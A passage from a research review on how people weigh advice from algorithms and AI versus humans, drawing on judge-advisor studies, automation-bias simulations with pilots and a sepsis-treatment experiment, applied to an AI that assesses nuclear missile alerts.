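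The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Yaniv had no category for very near advice, so he could not have seen the initial rise. The decline that Schultze and colleagues found for distant advice was statistically significant in only three of the six experiments, and not in the pooled data. It was also shallow enough that people still moved further in absolute terms as the advice got further away, by about 20% of their first estimate at the peak and about 40% when the advice was 150% away. A judge using Dworczak and Smolin's trust region would have stopped responding to extra distance at some point, but these students had no reason to suspect that their adviser was misaligned.

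Advice close to a judge's estimate also made the judge more confident. This gain shrank as the advice moved further away, and in the first experiment it disappeared once the advice was 35 to 40% away. Sharply contradictory advice therefore left people about as confident in their final answer as they had been in their first. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* notes that when a good adviser largely agrees with someone, that person's best guess hardly changes, and it links such advice to overconfidence. An AI that usually confirms the sensors could make officers trust the sensors more without improving the accuracy of anyone's judgments.

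*Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* shows that it can be rational to discount advice that is far from your own estimate if you know your own competence better than the adviser's. A large gap between the two estimates means that someone has made a large error, and a person who knows that their own errors are usually small will suspect the adviser.

In an invented example, a judge typically errs by 10 units, and the adviser is equally likely to be a good one who also errs by 10 or a poor one who errs by 50. Advice 10 units from the judge's own estimate probably comes from a good adviser and deserves a weight of 0.38. At 30 units the weight should be 0.18, and at 50 units, where the adviser is almost certainly poor, it should be 0.04. The students' weights fell far less than this, so they may have given distant advice too much weight, though nobody knows what they believed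 about their advisers.

On this account, a judge who knew exactly how accurate an AI was would have no reason to discount its advice for being far from their own estimate. Schultze and colleagues found no support for that prediction in their third experiment. They told some participants that their adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 and others that theirs had ranked 78th, and the weight participants gave the advice fell more steeply with distance for the better adviser. But participants could not tell from a rank how large the adviser's errors were.

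### One adviser against the rest

When an AI contradicts all the other instruments, its advice is usually far from both the judge's own view and the other instruments' readings, and people give less weight to advice that is distant in either way. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) gave judges several opinions at once. According to Schultze and colleagues, the judges seemed to drop the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people also discount an opinion that is extreme within a small set, at least when they see the set only once.

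Disagreement between sources can damage trust in all of them. *Conflict aversion* suggests that people dislike such disagreement partly because it makes them doubt the sources' credibility, and partly because they will have to disagree with somebody. An officer may find it easier to disagree with a machine than with the rest of the staff.

Discounting a dissenting report makes sense if the other reports are independent of each other. Suppose three instruments and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and a judge starts at even odds. If the instruments independently report an attack and the AI reports none, the probability of an attack is 94%. But if the three instruments are all repeating one satellite's reading, they count as a single source and the probability is 50%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the probability would be 77% if the instruments were independent and 17% if they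 shared a source. The judge sees three reports against one in every case, and can tell whether the three are independent only by knowing where they came from.

People can find this kind of agreement persuasive when they shouldn't. In a 2009 experiment by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, described by Schultze and colleagues, judges received three opinions that were drawn at random or chosen for being close to the judge's own. The chosen opinions agreed with one another more but carried less information. Judges who received them were much more likely to keep their first answer, and the paper's subtitle refers to why people might be more confident in their less accurate judgments. Schultze and colleagues note that the judges may have kept their answers partly because the advice was so close to them. The experiment is more like a commander who has chosen like-minded staff than like several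 displays fed by one sensor.

Collins, Percy and colleagues (2011) studied how people learn which sources to believe when advice comes alongside direct evidence. Normally, someone who has learned that one cue predicts an outcome pays little attention to a second cue that adds nothing, an effect called blocking. Blocking did not occur when people received advice and non-social cues together. This suggests people may credit a colleague, or perhaps an AI, for repeating what the sensors already show.

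### Learning from the adviser

The weight of advice measures only the effect of advice on a single question. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked whether advice on one question improves a person's first estimate on the next. In their first experiment, 189 students made ten estimates of distances between European capitals without advice, then 20 more with one adviser, a different adviser each time, or no adviser. First estimates were off by about 60% at the start. The error fell to 49% for students with one adviser and 46% for those with changing advisers, but did not improve for those without advice.

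Most of the benefit came from this learning. In the second phase, the final answers of students with advice were 28 percentage points more accurate than those of students without it. Only five of those points came from moving toward the advice on the question at hand. The students had apparently noticed that their guesses were generally too high or too low, and so picked up a better sense of scale.

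The other two experiments varied the adviser's quality. In one, 132 students judged the weight of household objects by sight. Advice from good and middling advisers improved their first estimates, and advice from a terrible adviser, whose average error was 523%, did not make them significantly worse. In the third experiment, 160 students had either the best or the worst adviser from an earlier group of 76, and half the students knew their adviser's rank. Only students with the best adviser improved, whether or not they knew the rank.

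An AI that officers use in years of exercises could therefore influence them even if they rarely defer to it. Their own estimates would drift toward the AI's, so a low weight of advice would understate its influence. If they also picked up its errors, their view would be a less independent check on it. But this learning depends on answering many similar questions and having a lot to learn, and real nuclear alerts provide little such practice.

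### Low stakes and numerical answers

Most of these participants were students answering trivia questions for small rewards, such as cinema vouchers or ten cents for a good answer, so they risked little by moving halfway toward a stranger's guess. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues analysed, participants dealt with the adviser only through a computer. Advisers typically gave a number without reasons.

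Yaniv cites one sign that people also discount advice when making serious personal decisions. A 1989 review found that genetic counselling, in which specialists advise people about the risk of passing on a disease, rarely changed decisions about having children dramatically. People's intentions beforehand were the best predictor of what they decided. Such decisions depend on values as well as facts, though, so sticking to an earlier intention is not necessarily a mistake.

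The findings on distance are especially hard to apply to a yes-or-no decision. An AI that reports only "attack" or "no attack" either agrees with the officer or contradicts them completely, so its advice can't be a moderate distance from the officer's judgment. If it gave a probability, it could disagree partially, but a president would still have to launch or wait.

The standard design also gives judges no way to look for more evidence. *Seeking advice* describes a version in which judges can consult as many other people's estimates as they like, and predicts that they will consult more when the first advice is far from their own view.

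## Experiments comparing advice from machines and from people

Most of the judges in those estimation experiments believed that their advice came from another person. Two papers shaped the debate over whether people treat a machine's advice differently, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. One found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and the other found that people give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm.

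### Losing trust after a visible error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The participants' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

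In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues varied what people saw before choosing a forecaster. Some watched the model make 10 or 15 predictions and learned the correct answer after each one. Others made predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

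In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human, even though the human made larger errors. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model outperform the human. In three of the four studies, even the people who saw this bet on the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

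The effect was weaker in the airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger, than in the first student study. The correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model, calculated from the test statistics, was 0.38 in the first student study but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

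Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the same study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. People who had watched it lowered their estimate to 15, which was still far too high. They were wrong, however, to bet on a human who would get only about 2 right. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better for them to bet on it.

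Officers who use an AI adviser in exercises will sometimes see it make mistakes. These results suggest that they would then give its advice less weight, even if its record were better than theirs. The model's errors in these studies were predictions that were too high or too low, so the studies don't show whether wrongly urging restraint would damage trust more than wrongly urging attack.

### The same advice with a different label

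In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. The advice in their first experiments was an average of many people's estimates, so either description was truthful, whether it was said to come from people or from an algorithm. In the first experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164.

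| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" or "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction between strangers | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Photograph again, human advice from one person | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Visual estimate, with the algorithm's method explained | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

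In each comparison by Logg and colleagues, participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, even when predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected participants to prefer the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still give its advice far too little weight. In the last experiment in the table, participants knew that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person chosen at random. Logg and colleagues calculate that participants should have adopted the algorithm's estimate, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it. Relative to the weight each deserved, they underweighted the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

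The human advisers were also strangers with no special skill. Logg and colleagues avoided comparing an algorithm with an expert because it is unclear how much weight a single expert deserves. That makes the results easier to interpret, but a commander would compare the AI with trained staff, and the preference for the algorithm might not hold in that case.

One experiment compared experts, 70 US national security professionals, with 301 online participants. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, and with the algorithm's advice their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. However, the accuracy result rests on only three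 forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that governments would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and they did impose them.

### How both findings can hold

Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had Dietvorst's control groups, who, as Logg and colleagues point out, either preferred the model or were indifferent. Both papers therefore fit a pattern in which people start out willing to use an algorithm and become less willing after seeing it make mistakes. But Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments after seeing it make errors.

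People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task with 403 new participants, none of whom saw any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore the ordinary tendency to discount anyone else's advice. This can't explain all of Dietvorst's results, because seeing the model err also made people less likely to bet on it when the alternative was someone else's estimate.

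The two papers also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants chose once between the model and the human, before seeing any of the predictions their choice would apply to. Logg's participants usually saw the advice and then adjusted their own answers toward it as much as they liked. A president facing an AI's warning would keep control of the decision, as Logg's participants did, but would have only two options.

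Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another explanation: people may welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This does not explain why these two papers' results differ, since Dietvorst's participants were predicting strangers' results. It fits medicine better. In a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, which Logg and colleagues describe, people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. That preference may have been sensible, since a doctor is an expert.

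### Capability and personal treatment

Some experiments find that people prefer advice from machines and others find the opposite, so researchers have looked for the conditions that produce each result. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* co-authored by Jackson Lu of MIT, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to require treating someone as an individual. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is better at identifying skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions depend on their unique circumstances.

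The meta-analysis measures preference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between average responses to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. Positive values favour AI. When both conditions held, people modestly preferred AI (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* removes eight outliers and breaks the results down further.

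| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

These are averages over very different studies. Even in the favourable case, 80% of new results are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies will find a preference for humans. The classification is also indirect. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each context for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the task needed. The studies did not randomly assign people to capable or incapable AI, so contexts in different cells of the table may differ in other ways.

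A missile alert involves no patient or customer who wants to be treated as an individual. If the account is right, an officer's preference for or against the AI's advice would therefore depend mainly on whether the AI seemed more capable than the people and sensors it contradicted. The AI's makers would struggle to show that it was more capable, because it has never been tested in a real attack.

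Two other meta-analyses find a smaller average preference for humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela) puts it at −0.21, based on 440 results from 76,142 participants. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) puts it at −0.15, based on 287 results from 119,358 participants, with individual results ranging from −2.04 to 1.53. *In Praise of Computation* reports that when people in diverse settings were offered a simple choice between a human and an algorithm, about half chose each.

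Li and colleagues also found that the reluctance is shrinking. After they accounted for differences between the studies, acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. Acceptance was also 0.34 higher for AI that advised people than for AI that carried out the task itself. This supports the idea that Dietvorst's all-or-nothing choice made the model harder to accept.

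### Rating advice and acting on it

People can approve of an AI's advice without being willing to follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to accept it. Bystanders rated human and AI content about equally, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For example, people might rate health plans from an AI and a human equally highly but be more likely to adopt the human's.

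The other evidence points the same way, though less clearly. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was lower in behaviour than in attitudes. The average effects were −0.17 for behaviour and −0.12 for attitudes, a difference that was not statistically significant. After they accounted for other differences between the studies, acceptance was significantly lower for behaviour, by 0.27.

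Officers who say in surveys that they would trust an AI may therefore follow it less than their answers suggest. But "behaviour" in Li's analysis includes stated intentions, and only 7 of the 287 results came from real-world settings. Logg's participants did revise their own estimates, sometimes with a prize for accuracy, and they favoured the algorithm, so the need to act does not always turn people against machines.

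### Do higher stakes increase aversion?

Several comparisons between studies support researchers' frequent claim that people become more averse to algorithms as the stakes rise. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found stronger aversion in high-stakes travel settings. In the meta-analysis of bystanders and decision-makers, the preference for human advice weakened when a decision seemed psychologically distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

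These comparisons do not isolate the effect of stakes, because public safety decisions also raise moral questions and medical ones involve private information. Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was about 0.2 lower for tasks with either feature. After they accounted for these features, whether the outcome affected people other than the user made no significant difference. However, only 33 results involved effects on others, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a moderate increase in aversion to a small decrease. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports in its supplementary analyses that emotional contexts, which high-stakes decisions might be expected to resemble, did not produce more aversion after adjusting for coders' ratings of AI capability.

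A better test varies the seriousness of the decision within one experiment, as Filiz and colleagues did in a 2023 study. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) cites the study as evidence of moral or emotional qualms about algorithms. Participants chose between human experts and a more accurate algorithm in situations ranging from evaluating medical scans to selecting recipes. They rejected the algorithm more often when a mistake would have had serious consequences. This result is the most direct support for the claim, but the consequences were imaginary, and scans and recipes differ in more than their stakes.

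Small real stakes seem to have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was 0.36 higher in studies that rewarded participants for performing well. Dietvorst and colleagues varied the payment rule within one study but kept the maximum bonus at $10, so they tested difficulty more than stakes. Participants who could earn money with less accurate predictions were more confident in themselves and less likely to choose the model.

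It is therefore plausible that people resist algorithms more when they imagine grave consequences, but nobody has shown that they do so when the consequences are real. Neither Li and colleagues nor *AI aversion or appreciation?* tested the direction of the advice as a factor, so their results cannot separate distrust of machines from reluctance to take a drastic step.

The stakes of a decision affect how confident someone should be before acting, but they don't change how strong an aligned AI's evidence is. Someone who gives an accurate AI less weight just because the decision is grave will therefore make more mistakes when mistakes do the most harm.

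### Advice from language models

Much of this evidence concerns older and simpler machines. Dietvorst's model was a statistical formula, and Logg's algorithm did little more than average other people's estimates. Neither could answer a question or argue for its conclusion. The articles in *AI aversion or appreciation?* date from 2022 or earlier, before chatbots came into wide use. Li's dataset is more recent and includes general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. People accepted these more readily than specialised systems, by 0.28, but they account for only 37 of the 287 results.

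A conversation with a current AI model may be far more persuasive than a label. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

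The chatbot influenced participants just as much when the experimenters said it belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's conflict of interest. Because participants knew about the conflict, this looks like too much trust, the opposite of algorithm aversion. They had no sensors or colleagues to contradict the chatbot, but they could have worked out the right answer by comparing the funds.

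## Simulations with pilots and clinicians who could check the machine

Since the early 1990s, researchers have run simulations in which pilots and clinicians receive wrong advice from a computer and can check it against other evidence, such as engine gauges or a patient's results. In the cockpit studies, the wrong advice was mostly to act, such as by shutting down an engine. The clinical studies are more varied, and one includes advice against particular treatments.

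### Pilots who obeyed a false warning

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported a simulation in which pilots faced an engine emergency. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Simulations with airline crews are usually small, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between them.

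Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a later simulation in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

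When they answered the questionnaire, the pilots rejected an argument that could have justified shutting down the engine. The argument is that an airliner can usually fly with one engine off, while a fire may destroy it, so pilots should act even on fairly weak evidence of a fire.

The pilots may have believed they had followed their own rule of requiring confirmation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who falsely remembers seeing a high engine temperature will think the warning was confirmed. Requiring confirmation is a weak safeguard if the warning can make people think they have seen it.

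The 1998 study also tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this study were more likely to overlook problems that the automation had not flagged.

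### An imperfect aid compared with no aid

Those simulations do not show whether pilots would be better off without the automation. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared students working with and without a computer aid in a simplified flight task. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

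| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though they could see instruments they knew were perfect. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. When the aid was silent, students who had it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments.

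The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. Even so, those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map were more likely to follow its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

The aid still helped students overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong. Per event, an error lost about four times as many correct responses as a correct announcement added. If those rates stayed the same, an aid would stop being useful once its accuracy fell below 80%, or four correct announcements for every error.

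In a 2007 review of experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids, Wickens and Dixon put the threshold somewhat lower, at about 70 to 75%. Below that, people did worse with an aid than without one. A lower figure makes sense if people check a poor aid more often than a good one. The threshold should also depend on how well people do alone, since an aid that is right 75% of the time is of little use to someone who is right 95% of the time.

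A figure like this is a poor way to judge an adviser on catastrophic decisions, because it counts every error equally. An aid that was right about thousands of routine radar tracks would pass easily, even if it was wrong about the one alert that led to a launch.

### A second person, a reminder and a warning about the bias

Cockpits and command posts have more than one person in them, but pairs did no better than individuals when Skitka repeated the flight task with 144 students. In the pairs, one student flew and the other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. As before, there were six opportunities for each kind of error. On average, students followed 3.3 wrong instructions and missed 1.9 unannounced events.

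Skitka's explanation draws on earlier research on *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. In one experiment she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. When a colleague and a computer are both monitoring the gauges, each may lead a person to put in less effort. She also mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which the problem persisted among two-person crews of real pilots, although that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

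Some students were told that they must verify all information from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each of its messages, but neither measure significantly reduced errors. Students who were taught about the bias itself, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. However, they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern for crews and training in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

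### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways people can follow a machine against the evidence. In *weak automation bias*, which they compare to negligence, the person hasn't looked at the evidence. In *strong automation bias*, the person has looked but trusts the machine more, and so has handed their judgment over to it.

To find out which of the two explained her results, Skitka made the contrary evidence impossible to miss. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft. After a loud bang, the computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose between the engines 18 times, with different stated accuracies for the computer and the gauges. Automation bias disappeared. The students nearly always followed the more accurate source, and they showed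 no significant preference when the two were equally accurate.

She concluded that the students in the flight task had mostly failed to look. That is encouraging for designers, because drawing attention to a gauge is easier than changing how much people believe it. But the students in the scenario study didn't just avoid the need to look. They were also told exactly how accurate each source was, which pilots seldom know, and they had no time limit or other task. Jovchevski and colleagues also mention earlier work by Skitka's group in which the contrary information was easy to see, and people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a computer that contradicted it. So people do sometimes see the contrary information and still defer to the computer, at least if they hold that belief.

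The distinction matters for an AI that says an alarm is false. Everyone in the command post already knows about the alarm, so nobody will accept the AI's advice because they overlooked the evidence against it. They would have to consider that evidence and still give the AI more weight. The pilots' near-total obedience to a false fire message is therefore a poor guide to how readily officers would believe such an AI. The missile alarm is closer to the fire message. If officers tend to accept the first machine that announces a problem, they will favour the alarm over the AI.

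### When the computer advised holding back

In almost all of this work, only the computer indicated that action was needed, and the gauges did not. People may therefore have been responding to any signal to act, rather than favoring the computer. Skitka separated these explanations by adding two scenarios in which only the gauges indicated that action was needed.

In one study, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where an emergency shutdown would leave thousands of homes without electricity for hours. For half of them, the computer reported that the reactor was overheating and recommended a shutdown, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated overheating, but the computer reported no problem, even after a second check. The computer and the gauges were each either 80% or 90% accurate, in all four combinations.

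Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. This means students followed the computer 68% of the time when it recommended a shutdown and 31% of the time when it recommended against one. They chose the shutdown about two-thirds of the time whichever source recommended it, so the computer had no advantage over the gauges.

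Shutting down a reactor is drastic but also safe, so this result is less discouraging for an AI that urges restraint than it first appears. Students preferred a shutdown much more strongly when they read that an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the other scenario, 69 students imagined a possible engine fault while driving at night. They tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, whichever source reported the fault, but showed no preference for stopping in a dangerous one.

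These results may mean that people prefer acting to doing nothing, or that they prefer whichever option seems to avoid the worst outcome. In a missile alert, a preference for acting would favour a launch. A preference for avoiding the worst outcome could favour waiting, if officers mainly feared starting a nuclear war, or launching, if they mainly feared losing their forces in a first strike. The scenarios do not show which explanation is right, because in the reactor and the safe neighbourhood the drastic step was also the cautious one. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the participants were students.

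### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Most of those participants had little time to learn how a machine behaves. Operators who work with one for longer adjust to the kind of mistake it makes. False alarms mainly make them less likely to respond to its alarms, while misses mainly make them less likely to assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

In a series of experiments published between 2003 and 2006, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a simulated drone and detect system failures with the help of an imperfect automated aid. When the aid gave many false alarms, participants began to ignore its alarms, including the real ones. When it missed many failures, they watched the gauges more closely and neglected their other tasks. They also responded faster to its alarms, which suggests that they were no longer checking them first. In 2014, Sanchez and colleagues also found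 that people whose aid often missed problems stopped trusting it when it was silent but trusted every alarm it gave.

An AI that assesses alerts would build up two reputations in the same way. Officers would learn to doubt its confirmations if it often confirmed false alerts, and its dismissals if it dismissed real ones. The second mistake would do the most to make officers ignore its "false alarm" reports, so makers who want those reports heeded should keep the AI from giving them too readily. The theory of an adviser with a known leaning supports the same conclusion, because a dismissal is strong evidence only if the AI seldom dismisses real attacks.

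People don't always judge each instrument separately. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported in 2013 that one unreliable gauge or indicator can lower trust in a whole system. A satellite sensor with a history of false alarms might make officers more willing to believe an AI that contradicts it, or it might make them distrust all their machines, including the AI.

Some mistakes also reduce trust less than others. Lees and Lee (2007) distinguished false alarms from *unnecessary* alarms, in which the machine rated a situation as more hazardous than the person did. False alarms lowered trust and compliance, but unnecessary alarms raised them. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lose trust in a machine when it fails at something they find easy, but not when it fails at something they find hard. An AI that wrongly attributed an alert to a solar storm during a real one would probably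 lose less trust than an AI that gave no reason. Lyons and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of giving reasons more directly, using a planner that recommended emergency landing sites. Pilots trusted it most when it explained the logic of its recommendations and least when it gave no rationale. Trust is not the same as compliance, though, and the pilots in the false-fire simulation described one standard and acted on another.

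### Physicians choosing a treatment for sepsis

Doctors who decide on treatment use AI differently, since they are used to making the diagnosis themselves and seldom have only two options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on how these doctors use advice that is often wrong, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

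Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and may later need to remove excess fluid. Too much of any of these treatments can harm the patient. The AI in the experiment compared each patient with 100 similar past patients and favoured the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

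In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case where doctors most wanted help, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Sivaraman and colleagues chose six such cases for their experiment, each with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans for the next four hours. Five sepsis specialists rated every plan in advance without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers called the top-rated plans for each case optimal.

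The participants were 228 critical-care physicians in the United States, most with more than five years in intensive care. Each physician decided on four to six of the cases, including one without AI. For the other cases, the experimenters randomly assigned each physician one kind of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
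|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. But physicians who received a single recommendation did significantly better than those who received a list of options to avoid, and far better than they would have done by following the recommendation. They scored 56%, but should have scored about 47% if they had ignored it. The difference is puzzling unless it is partly luck.

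Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by looking at how close each decision was to the AI's. They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted a plan as adjacent if it was one step away from the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose adjacent plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they chose adjacent plans 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without AI. Under poor advice, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. A weak recommendation seems to have made the physicians think again and correct it. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

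This explanation is plausible but less secure than the main result. The researchers added the analysis after collecting the data. The rise in adjacent plans under poor advice was not statistically significant by itself, although the difference between the good and poor cases was. The physicians were also not good at spotting bad advice. They adopted the exact recommendation 26.8% of the time, compared with the 8.0% of the time they would have chosen it anyway, and this increase was no larger when the recommendation was good.

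People can correct a recommendation in this way only if a similar option is available. A doctor can accept the AI's advice on fluids and change its advice on vasopressors, but a president who receives a "false alarm" report can't make a similarly small adjustment to the decision whether to launch. A president can take steps short of a launch, such as dispersing bombers or moving officials to safety, and an AI that recommended one of these would give people more room to improve on its advice than one that addressed only the final decision.

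### Advice against a treatment

The list of options to avoid is the most relevant to whether people will heed an AI that tells them not to do something. The designers hoped that a physician leaning toward a treatment would reconsider after seeing it listed as high-risk.

They divided the cases by whether following the list should raise or lower the share of optimal decisions. In the three cases where the advice was good, it had almost no effect, and physicians chose the listed treatments 5.2% of the time without AI and 5.0% with it. In the three cases where the advice was poor, because it warned against a treatment that the specialists rated highly, physicians' use of the listed treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, a statistically significant drop.

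The AI appeared to deter physicians only when it was wrong, probably because the good advice told them to avoid treatments that hardly anyone wanted. The poor advice contradicted a substantial minority, and most of them followed it. The share choosing the treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so about three in four of the physicians who would have chosen it chose something else. By the same kind of estimate, the single recommendation persuaded only about one in five of those who would otherwise have chosen differently. Both estimates compare separate groups, because nobody recorded physicians' choices both before and after the advice, and few physicians favoured the listed treatments.

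So experts can be quite easy to talk out of an option, and they did not distinguish well between good and bad reasons for dropping it. This is partly because they lose little by giving up one plan when a dozen others remain. The physicians who dropped the listed treatment could still treat the patient. Accepting advice against the only response that seems adequate is much harder.

Advice on what to "avoid" could be a warning against doing too little, since one possible plan was to give neither fluids nor vasopressors. Recommendations could also be for less treatment, as in the researchers' example of stopping fluids and weaning the patient off vasopressors. They did not compare advice to do more with advice to do less, although their data might allow it.

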